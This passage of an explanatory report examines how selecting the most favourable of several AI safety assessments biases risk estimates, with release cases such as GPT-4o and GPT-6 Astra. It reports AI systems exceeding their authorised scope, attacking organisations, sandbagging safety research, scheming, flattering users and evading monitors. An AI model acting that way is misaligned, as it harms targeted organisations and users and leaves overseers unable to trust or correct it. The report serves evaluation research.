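All these tasks measure accuracy, and the largest model that proposed changes had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. But the arithmetic of selection doesn't depend on what the test measures. A developer that repeatedly patches a model and reruns the same short safety test should expect the final score to overstate the model's safety.

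### When selection makes an update look worse

Selection can also make an auditor too pessimistic. Suppose a company tests three versions of a model and keeps the best, which scores 72% although its true accuracy is 70%. The company then trains it further, and its true accuracy rises to 71%. Luck had raised the old score by two points, but it raises the new version's score on the same questions by only half a point, to 71.5%. The measured score therefore falls by half a point even though true accuracy rose by one point.

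Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured this effect by choosing the best of three models on 256 questions and then training it further. The chosen model's score was too high by 1.3 to 3.3 points on average, depending on the study, but its score after further training was too high by at most 1.5 points. Reusing the questions to compare the two models therefore understated the benefit of the training by 1.1 to 1.75 points.

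An auditor who reuses the old questions is therefore less likely to approve a useless update. Chen and Li use a McNemar test, which compares how many questions only the new version gets right with how many only the old version gets right. They prove that this test approves a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time, even though the company picked the old version for its score on the same questions. Reuse also saves work because the company already has the old version's answers, so 256 new answers allow 256 comparisons instead of 128.

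The guarantee requires the company to keep the version with the highest score, mark both versions by the same right-or-wrong rule, draw the questions independently, and choose its method of updating before it sees any test results. Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails because the company used the test to choose the update.

This last condition explains why the two papers don't conflict. Hu and Tang's systems choose the best of four new versions on the reused questions, so luck raises the new version's score as well as the old one's. Their data show both effects. With 16 questions, the gain from replacing an already selected version was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points their model predicts for a fresh set of questions.

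In practice, the protection made little difference. In one experiment with 24 helpful and 24 harmful updates, the audit with reused questions approved 22 of the helpful updates, and an audit with only new questions approved 21. Neither approved any harmful ones. Reuse helped more in an earlier set of 112 helpful updates, where the audit with reused questions approved 99 and the audit with new questions approved 86.

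The protection also applies only to comparisons between versions. If a company picks the version that gives the fewest dangerous answers and then patches it, the same test will tend to understate how much the patch helped. But it will still tend to understate how dangerous the model is, which is what matters if the company has promised to keep the risk below a fixed limit.

### Private tests before a public ranking

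Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many models privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested ten between January and March. Academic laboratories tested none, perhaps because they didn't know that private testing was allowed.

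The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulation, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. On the usual scale for such scores, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

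Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, a difference due to luck, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. By the formula for the best of several estimates, the top score among 27 equally good models would be about 20 points too high.

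A larger gain would require real differences between the variants. Two versions of another model that its developers considered about equally good scored 1097 and 1059. When a developer publishes the better of two such models, part of the gain is real, since voters probably prefer it. The published score is still too high, and a rival who submitted only one model is at a disadvantage.

Voters' preferences may also be a poor guide to other uses. When the researchers trained a model partly on data from the leaderboard, its success rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Testing it on new questions from the same leaderboard would not reveal this problem, because the model has adapted to that kind of question. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

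### When a model evaluates its own recommendations

A new set of data doesn't always remove the bias. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin found gains of 60% in simulations where the true effect was zero. They also surveyed papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 and found 55 that built a statistical model from data, used it to choose a policy and reported how much the policy would help. All but two estimated the benefit with a model of the same kind, and 35 used the same model. Only five tried to correct for the winner's curse.

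Nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily up to 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero. A straight line fits the data almost perfectly, so the model recommends the maximum dose and predicts nearly the greatest possible benefit, but the real benefit is zero. More data of the same kind would give the same line. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit selects the one region where an otherwise accurate model is badly wrong.

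The simulations placed refugees in 43 American locations. Some people were more likely to find work than others, and some places had more jobs, but nobody had a special advantage in any particular place. Since every place was full, moving people around couldn't raise total employment. The models still predicted large gains because chance patterns made some placements look like good matches.

One way to avoid this is to count only refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them, and to give more weight to those whose placement was less likely. This method doesn't need a model of employment, and it is unbiased if the original placements were effectively random. But with 43 places, few refugees match, so the estimate is very noisy.

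Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applying this method to real placements. Several of them had written the 2018 study whose method the simulations copied. The table shows estimated gains in the employment rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | Model's own estimate | Estimate without a model | Estimate combining both |
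|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| All placements in 2016 | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues found no evidence of a winner's curse. In some other versions of the analysis, the estimates made without a model were well above the model's. The researchers suggest their models may have understated the differences between places, because the methods they used pull extreme predictions towards the average. These results make it unlikely that the original gains were entirely spurious, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a true gain half the size the model predicted.

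AI developers could make the same mistake with automatic graders. A developer who uses a grader to choose between versions of a model will favour versions whose misbehaviour the grader overlooks, so the same grader will tend to underestimate how often the chosen version misbehaves. Grading new conversations with it would not correct this, but using people or a different grader might.

### Buying on the vendor's figures

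A buyer who picks the product with the best claimed results may be choosing among results that vendors have already selected. Suppose five products each detect 70% of cases of a disease, and each vendor measures this on 100 patients. On average, the best of the five claims will be about 75%. If each vendor tested ten equally good versions and reported only the best result, the top claim would average about 80%, but the buyer would still get a product that detects 70%.

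The best-known failure of a vendor's claims in medical AI was larger. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, offered a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that the figure was 63%. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

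A later study at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), reported a figure of 62% when counting only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to about 50% when the study also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect the disease. The model had apparently been picking up signs of the doctors' suspicions.

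Chance errors in a large test are far too small to explain this gap. Differences between hospitals, in the definition of sepsis and in the timing of predictions are more likely causes, and comparing more vendors who tested the same way would not have revealed them. Many hospitals presumably also chose the model because they already used Epic's software. The case therefore shows how far a vendor's claim can fall short, but it doesn't measure the winner's curse because, as with software contracts, the effect of choosing the best offer is hard to separate from other problems.

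In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, in ways that reflect the results they expect in practice. An agency that can't inspect a system may query it and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The second option is weaker because the vendor could test several versions and report the best result.

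### Forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

Williams and colleagues have come closest to measuring disappointment after an AI release. They predicted how often OpenAI's models would misbehave, then counted how often they did. The predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, but that figure doesn't show whether they tended to be too high or too low. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour. Twelve forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was right.

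That split could easily be chance, but the large misses were all in one direction. Nine forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. They include the following, given as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Supporting extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 |
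| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 |

Actual rates were typically 1.5 times the forecasts (the geometric mean of the 20 ratios), or 1.3 times without the calculator case. Forecasts for two earlier releases also tended to be too low. For nine kinds of forbidden content across all three releases, 18 of the 27 forecasts were too low and eight were too high. This is weaker evidence than 27 independent forecasts would be, because the forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective and errors within one release are related.

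The winner's curse is probably not the main cause of the forecast errors, since the researchers didn't choose the lowest of several forecasts and most of the largest errors came from flaws in the simulation. Selection could still contribute if OpenAI is more likely to release a model with low forecasts. Checking this would require forecasts for models OpenAI held back, and those models have no actual rates to compare the forecasts with.

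The GPT-5.4 forecasts also differ from those OpenAI had when it released the model. The researchers made their first forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and revised them in April after improving the simulation. They had not yet looked at the actual rates, so the test was fair, but it measures the accuracy of the improved method rather than the error in the information OpenAI had at release.

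A simple rule, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, did about as well overall as simulation. Its forecast was worse for 11 of the 20 behaviours and better for nine. Simulation was more useful where behaviour changed a lot, and beat the rule in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI made similar estimates of forbidden content before releasing GPT-5.5, so further comparisons should be possible.

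These methods are much less informative about rare, severe harm. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations to examine after the release, and calculated that they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. Smaller tests are far less sensitive. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 256 questions will show no failure 97% of the time. A developer that compared five such models would see five perfect scores 88% of the time, and in those cases would not learn which model is safest or how large the risk is.

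## Release decisions in which assessments conflicted

Assessors disagreed about several AI models that developers released or held back in 2025 and 2026, but none of the public cases is a clear example of the winner's curse. In most cases, the assessors had measured different things, or nobody had tested for the fault that mattered. Developers followed the more favourable assessment in some cases and the less favourable one in others. The cases can be compared by what the assessments found, whether they measured the same risk, which one the developer followed and what people learned later.

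### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had this evidence before the launch:

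- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good.
- In a trial, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI also ran safety tests, mostly concerning users with malicious aims. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too much. The experts hadn't named sycophancy as the problem either, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the experts' doubts but launched it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

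The company thus followed the more favourable evidence, which was favourable because of bias rather than chance. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of ratings to judge its trials. A model that has learned to please users in the short run will do well in a trial that measures whether it pleases them. A larger trial would have had the same bias.

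The experts' vague doubts may have been stronger evidence than they seemed. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and experts feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates and a tenth of the sound ones. When they express unease about an update, the chance that it is faulty is 36%. If 90% of sound updates and 20% of faulty ones do well in a user trial, a good result lowers that chance to 11%. But if faulty updates please users as often as sound ones do, a good result leaves it at 36%. For sycophancy, OpenAI's trial was probably closer to the second case.

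This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the experts may have had similar doubts about some that turned out fine. The optimizer's curse may also have played a small part, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. However, OpenAI's early view was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, which would be a different kind of error.

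Commercial pressure is another possible cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that AI companies have an incentive to make products that users enjoy, and lists several moves OpenAI made shortly before the launch. On 10 April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Five days later OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before deployment. Neither move is evidence of why OpenAI launched this update, and more testing time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for sycophancy.

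Users reported, among other things, that the model had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not arranged for anyone to verify the changes independently. The lack of a sycophancy test explains this case better than the winner's curse does.

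### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming and deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card (2025), a document on testing that developers publish with a new release. When Apollo strongly urged the early version to pursue a goal in tests, it schemed and deceived people at high rates.

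Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed much of the problem to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set the model up, and discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Anthropic trained the model further, found in its own tests that the problem was largely gone, and released the final version in May 2025.

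Apollo judged an early version of the model, and Anthropic broadly agreed with that judgment. The clearance applied to a later version. Because the two didn't disagree about the same version, the case doesn't fit the winner's curse, but it raises the problem of retraining a model until it passes. How far one can trust the final result depends on how likely the repair was to work and on who checked it.

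In the earlier retraining example, where a repair worked 20% of the time, a model that passed had a one-in-three chance of being unsafe. A developer that has found a specific cause should do better. If the repair works 80% of the time, the chance falls to 3%, or to 10% with the lenient assessor from another example above. A developer's own team isn't necessarily lenient, but readers of the system card had Apollo's verdict on the early version and Anthropic's on the final one. The early version never reached customers, so nobody can compare Apollo's advice with the results of releasing that version.

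### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skill. Some of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with live internet access when the model took two actions outside the simulated networks it was allowed to attack. AISI had named those networks but hadn't explicitly told the model how it could use the internet. OpenAI reported that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

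Both organisations then built tests of whether OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would also exceed its instructions. OpenAI took the hardest problems in an existing hacking test and planted an easier target nearby that the model had no authority to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. When OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September, it gave the figures as 48% and 0%.

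AISI simulated a difficult cybersecurity test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers and websites, so Astra could do no real harm. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) against an open-source project outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, though on a smaller set of tests (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026).

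Astra was therefore safer than its predecessor by OpenAI's test but more dangerous by AISI's. The table also lists other tests of similar behaviour from OpenAI's system card, including one by Apollo.

| Behaviour | Assessor | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Trying to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
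| Working around a warning during office tasks | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Falsifying data labels in simulated research | Apollo | 0.17% | 36% |
| Full supply-chain attack in a simulation | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every test but the last. The tests presented different temptations, and a model that behaves well under one can misbehave under another. Some situations were also far more serious than others.

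Chance can't explain the conflict. The system card reports 60 attacks in 499 AISI simulation runs, or 12%, possibly lower than the 29.2% because the scenarios or the definition of an attack differed. Even if Astra attacked planted targets only 12% of the time, OpenAI would have had a 0.2% chance of seeing no attacks in as few as 50 runs. The winner's curse in its pure form requires noise, which was a minor part of this disagreement.

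Safeguards don't explain the difference between the two results either, because both AISI and OpenAI ran their tests without cyber safeguards. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block unsanctioned hacking, to measure what the model would attempt if nothing intervened, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* on the earlier test explains that the institute often tests models under such permissive conditions to learn what they could do. The 29.2% is therefore not a forecast of how often Astra would complete such an attack for a customer.

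Clearer instructions greatly reduced the number of attacks. When AISI repeated the ten scenarios most likely to cause attacks and stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In OpenAI's published results, explicitly ruling out internet access reduced full attacks from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

Astra's true rate of overstepping depends on how often people give it unclear instructions, so neither figure is that rate. If it behaved as it did in the runs that OpenAI published, Astra would attack in 1.6% of difficult hacking tasks when a tenth of them left internet access unclear, and in 6.2% when half did.

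Two other features of AISI's simulations could have raised or lowered the rate. Astra asked for permission in 81% of a subset of runs, but the only reply was an automatic instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, whereas a human user might have refused. Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected its behaviour. The same doubt applies in the opposite direction to OpenAI's test, because a model that suspected a trap would have had a reason to behave well.

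The system card describes AISI's findings and apparently did so at launch, since its change log does not list them as a later addition. But they were much less prominent than the favourable results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on launch day, described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and did not mention AISI's simulations. AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

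On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to explain what could be concluded from the 0% result, which it left unchanged. OpenAI had built the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident and had not created training exercises to match it, although the model's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The revised card also warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, a warning missing from the launch announcement, which had reported the 0%.

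Apollo gave a similar warning about its low figure. It had only three days to test the model, and in about half of the samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. A reader who took only the 0.17% from the table would wrongly treat Apollo as having cleared the model.

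OpenAI released Astra despite AISI's less favourable result, but it may not have ignored that result. It began with a limited release to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and monitored outside customers' use of the model for misbehaviour. It also had a commercial reason to launch, since it was competing with Anthropic and presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. The public record doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gave to any of these factors.

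### Better behaviour that was harder to check

OpenAI's own findings about Astra were also mixed. Its behavioural tests found that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but other tests found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it took this decline in monitorability seriously, but that the behavioural results made it confident in releasing the model.

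The fall in flagged misbehaviour and the loss of monitorability are different findings, but the second affects how far to trust the first. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. The real difference in detection may have been much smaller, because monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor. Still, a decision-maker shouldn't treat the two findings as fully independent.

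Later evidence suggests that the less favourable finding deserved attention. In November OpenAI disclosed that Astra had quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company's monitors mostly missed this, Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (2026).

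AISI had looked for a similar problem before the release, and found no cases in which Astra sabotaged safety research unprompted and very few in which it refused to help with such research. AISI's tasks may have differed from those on which Astra later held back, and AISI had cautioned that its tests covered only a small range of behaviour. But if the two problems are related, the developer and an outside assessor made the same error, and choosing the less favourable of their assessments would not have prevented it.

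### When the unfavourable assessment prevailed

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

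Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the model, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay and quoted Jain's judgement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so in practice it skipped a version.

The conflict here was between the model's capabilities and its safety. The reports don't describe a second safety assessment that had cleared GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had no lower estimate of the same risk to choose. The decision shows that a developer can let an unfavourable result stop a launch despite the commercial cost. It may have been easier because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

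The comparison with the previous model could also have been harsher than it looked. If one of the two evaluations was the test on which GPT-6 Astra had scored 0%, the new version could at best have matched that score, and a single failure would have counted as a decline. Chen and Li measured a similar effect, in which a lucky score for the old version makes the new one look worse. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether this happened, and Jain's description suggests the broader problem that the model was too persistent.

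OpenAI had already taken the stricter view of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. In early August it slowed work on the model because of its own test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first such commitment by a frontier developer. OpenAI later concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company therefore had to strengthen its safeguards before the release in September.

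Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, was somewhat milder. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's own tests had included a success against a hardened operating system. The two assessors used different targets, and a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, so OpenAI was right not to average the results. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported another success, in which Astra, with safeguards off, solved a simulated company network that its designers had built without a deliberate way in. That fits OpenAI's stricter rating, though a single simulated network can't establish what the model could do against real ones.

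When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Each company was judging its own models and safeguards, so both could have been right. The difference between their decisions would matter for the unilateralist's curse if their models carried similar risks, because the public would then face whatever risk the less cautious company accepted.

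In another case, the US government overruled Anthropic, which evidently thought its two most advanced models were safe enough to offer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare described the episode in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

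Either party could keep the models off the market, which is the reverse of a rule under which one clearance is enough. Bostrom and colleagues would expect such an arrangement to err towards blocking too much. Whether it did so here is unclear, because the models' return could mean that the department had been too cautious, that somebody had fixed a problem, or that the government's priorities had changed. An export control order is also not a risk estimate, and national security officials may have been concerned about something Anthropic had not tested.

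### Staff and executives at the same company

In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

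In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. The spokesperson also argued that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Anthropic's last point affects what counts as a release decision. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, so a developer can cause harm by acting on an optimistic assessment long before it offers a model to customers. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies, where they would get fewer outside assessments than released models.

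The dispute resembles the one between NASA's engineers and managers, but Feynman had risk estimates from both sides, and Mills reports none. Staff and executives might agree that a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm and disagree only about whether that is acceptable, in which case neither side has underestimated the risk. If staff put the chance at 10% and executives at 1%, at least one estimate is poor, and a decision based on the executives' figure could well be too optimistic. The employees' fears about profits suggest that this bias would come more from incentives than from chance.

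The number of worried employees is also weaker evidence than it seems. They work with the same models, know about the same incidents and talk to each other, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, the average judgement of 24 employees would be about as reliable as that of two independent people. Journalists are more likely to hear from alarmed staff than from others. But these employees have seen models that no outsider has tested, which is a good reason to take their judgement seriously.

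Nobody can yet check who is right, because the companies have not released the models. If they never release them, the employees' estimate of what would have happened will remain untested, as with the early version of Claude Opus 4.

### Why the public cases can't give a rate

These cases can't show how often developers act on the most favourable of several assessments, because the public learned about them for reasons closely connected to how they turned out. OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-4o because the update had failed, and it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when doing so could show that it was careful. A developer has little reason to describe a launch that went well despite an assessor's doubts.

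Suppose assessments conflict in 40 release decisions. In 20 of them, developers follow the favourable assessment and launch, and in the other 20 they follow the unfavourable one and hold back. The public hears about three of the launches because they led to visible trouble. If companies also announce ten of the decisions to hold back, developers will seem to have followed the favourable assessment in three cases out of 13, or 23%. If companies announce only one, the share will seem to be three out of four. The true share is 50% in both examples.

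The number of assessments is also unknown. Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a new version, and asked who had approved the GPT-4o update and how it had scored. Without such information, outsiders can't tell whether a favourable result was the only result or the best of ten. The Astra system card is far more detailed than the account of GPT-4o, but it too covers the version OpenAI decided to release and not every candidate it considered.

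A complete list of decisions would show how often the favourable assessment prevailed, but not how often it was wrong. Flattery by a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users became obvious within two days, but an underestimate of a rare, serious harm could stay hidden through many releases.

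## What reduces the bias

A developer with five assessments of its model can avoid the winner's curse by averaging them, at no extra expense. The other remedies are mostly for people who see only one figure, or who suspect that the developer picked an assessor for its leniency. An error that all the assessors share is harder to remove, because no way of combining their reports eliminates it.

### Averaging the assessments

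The mean of several unbiased reports is itself unbiased, since nobody has picked a report for being low. It is also usually less noisy than a single report. With n assessors whose errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

The term (1−ρ)/n comes from the assessors' individual errors and shrinks as their number grows. The term ρ comes from the error they share, and Arbuzov points out that adding assessors can't bring the variance below ρσ². The table shows the factor by which the geometric mean typically misses the true risk if σ is half an order of magnitude.

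| Assessors | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

If assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, any number of assessors is at best as accurate as two independent ones. Money is therefore better spent on a different method than on more assessors who use the same one. With five such assessors, adding a sixth of the same kind leaves the typical error at a factor of 2.4. Adding one whose errors are unrelated to theirs lowers it to 2.0, if the decision-maker gives that assessor 37.5% of the weight.

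One dishonest or careless assessor can distort a mean more than a median. A report that is 100 times too low reduces the geometric mean of five reports by a factor of 2.5, but typically reduces the median by a factor of only 1.4. The median would fall no further if that report were a million times too low. However, when everyone is honest, the median of five is about 20% noisier than the mean.

Averaging makes sense only for estimates of the same risk that could each be too high or too low, so a decision-maker should not average one team's successful attack with another team's failed one.

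### Correcting an estimate after choosing it

A buyer who has picked one system out of several can correct that system's risk estimate by shrinkage, which moves the estimate toward the centre of the true risks. In an earlier example, a hospital chose the system with the lowest of five risk estimates, typically 0.15%. True risks centred on 1%, and both the true risks and the estimation errors had a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. On a log scale, the hospital should keep a share τ²/(σ²+τ²) of the distance between its estimate and 1%, where τ² is the variance of the true risks and σ² is the variance of the errors. The two variances are equal here, so the hospital keeps half the distance and gets a corrected estimate of 0.39%, the typical true risk of the system it chose.

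Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. With 16 test questions, the measured advantage of the winning rewrites was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced that error to 0.6 points. However, a single run gave only a rough idea of how much to shrink.

They also derive how large a measured gain should be before a developer accepts a change. Suppose proposed changes do 2 points of harm on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 6 points. The developer should then accept a change only if it measures at least 8 points better than the current version (2 × 6²/3²). The same reasoning would apply to safety patches if most patches did harm and the developer knew the same three quantities for them.

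The main weakness of shrinkage is that it depends on the prior. If the hospital had expected risks around 0.1% instead of 1%, the correction would have lowered its estimate to 0.12%. A developer that sets its own prior can bring back the optimism that shrinkage was meant to remove. Somebody else should therefore set the prior, using the record of similar systems if one exists, such as the record for rockets that NASA's managers rejected.

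This formula also shrinks the figure too little when it is the lowest of several assessments of one system. With a true risk of 1%, the lowest of five is typically 0.26%, and moving it halfway to 1% on the log scale gives only 0.51%. The reader has to correct the figure for the number of assessments before shrinking it, by adding σ·√(1−ρ)·m(n) on the log scale.

Readers often don't know how many assessments a developer sought. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 0.2%, σ is half an order of magnitude, and a reader thinks it equally likely that the developer sought one, three or ten independent assessments. The average correction is 0.4 orders of magnitude, so the reader's best estimate is 0.5%. This is unfair to a developer that sought only one assessment, whose 0.2% needs no correction, and too generous to one that sought ten, whose risk should be estimated at about 1.2%.

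A buyer comparing several systems without a reliable prior can use statistical methods designed for selected winners, such as those of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey. Bastani and Bastani describe these methods as estimating an option's benefit conditional on its having been selected. For example, suppose the safest-looking system has an estimated risk of 0.1%, with σ again at half an order of magnitude. One such correction finds the true risk at which 0.1% would be the median estimate among the cases where this system beat the runner-up:

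- If the runner-up's estimate is 1%, the winner's stays at 0.1%.
- If the runner-up's is 0.2%, the winner's rises to about 0.25%.
- If the runner-up's is 0.15%, the winner's rises to about 0.7%.

This correction is very small when the winner leads clearly. A narrow lead is weak evidence of how safe the winner is, so the correction is larger, but it grows without limit as the runner-up gets closer and can overshoot badly. Bastani and Bastani add that methods of this kind all assume, in some form, that the estimates were unbiased before anyone chose among them.

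### Testing again on fresh data

If an assessment came out lowest by luck, a new test will usually not be as lucky. The new result is unbiased as long as the developer uses it whatever it turns out to be. Hu and Tang removed the average bias this way with 64 new questions.

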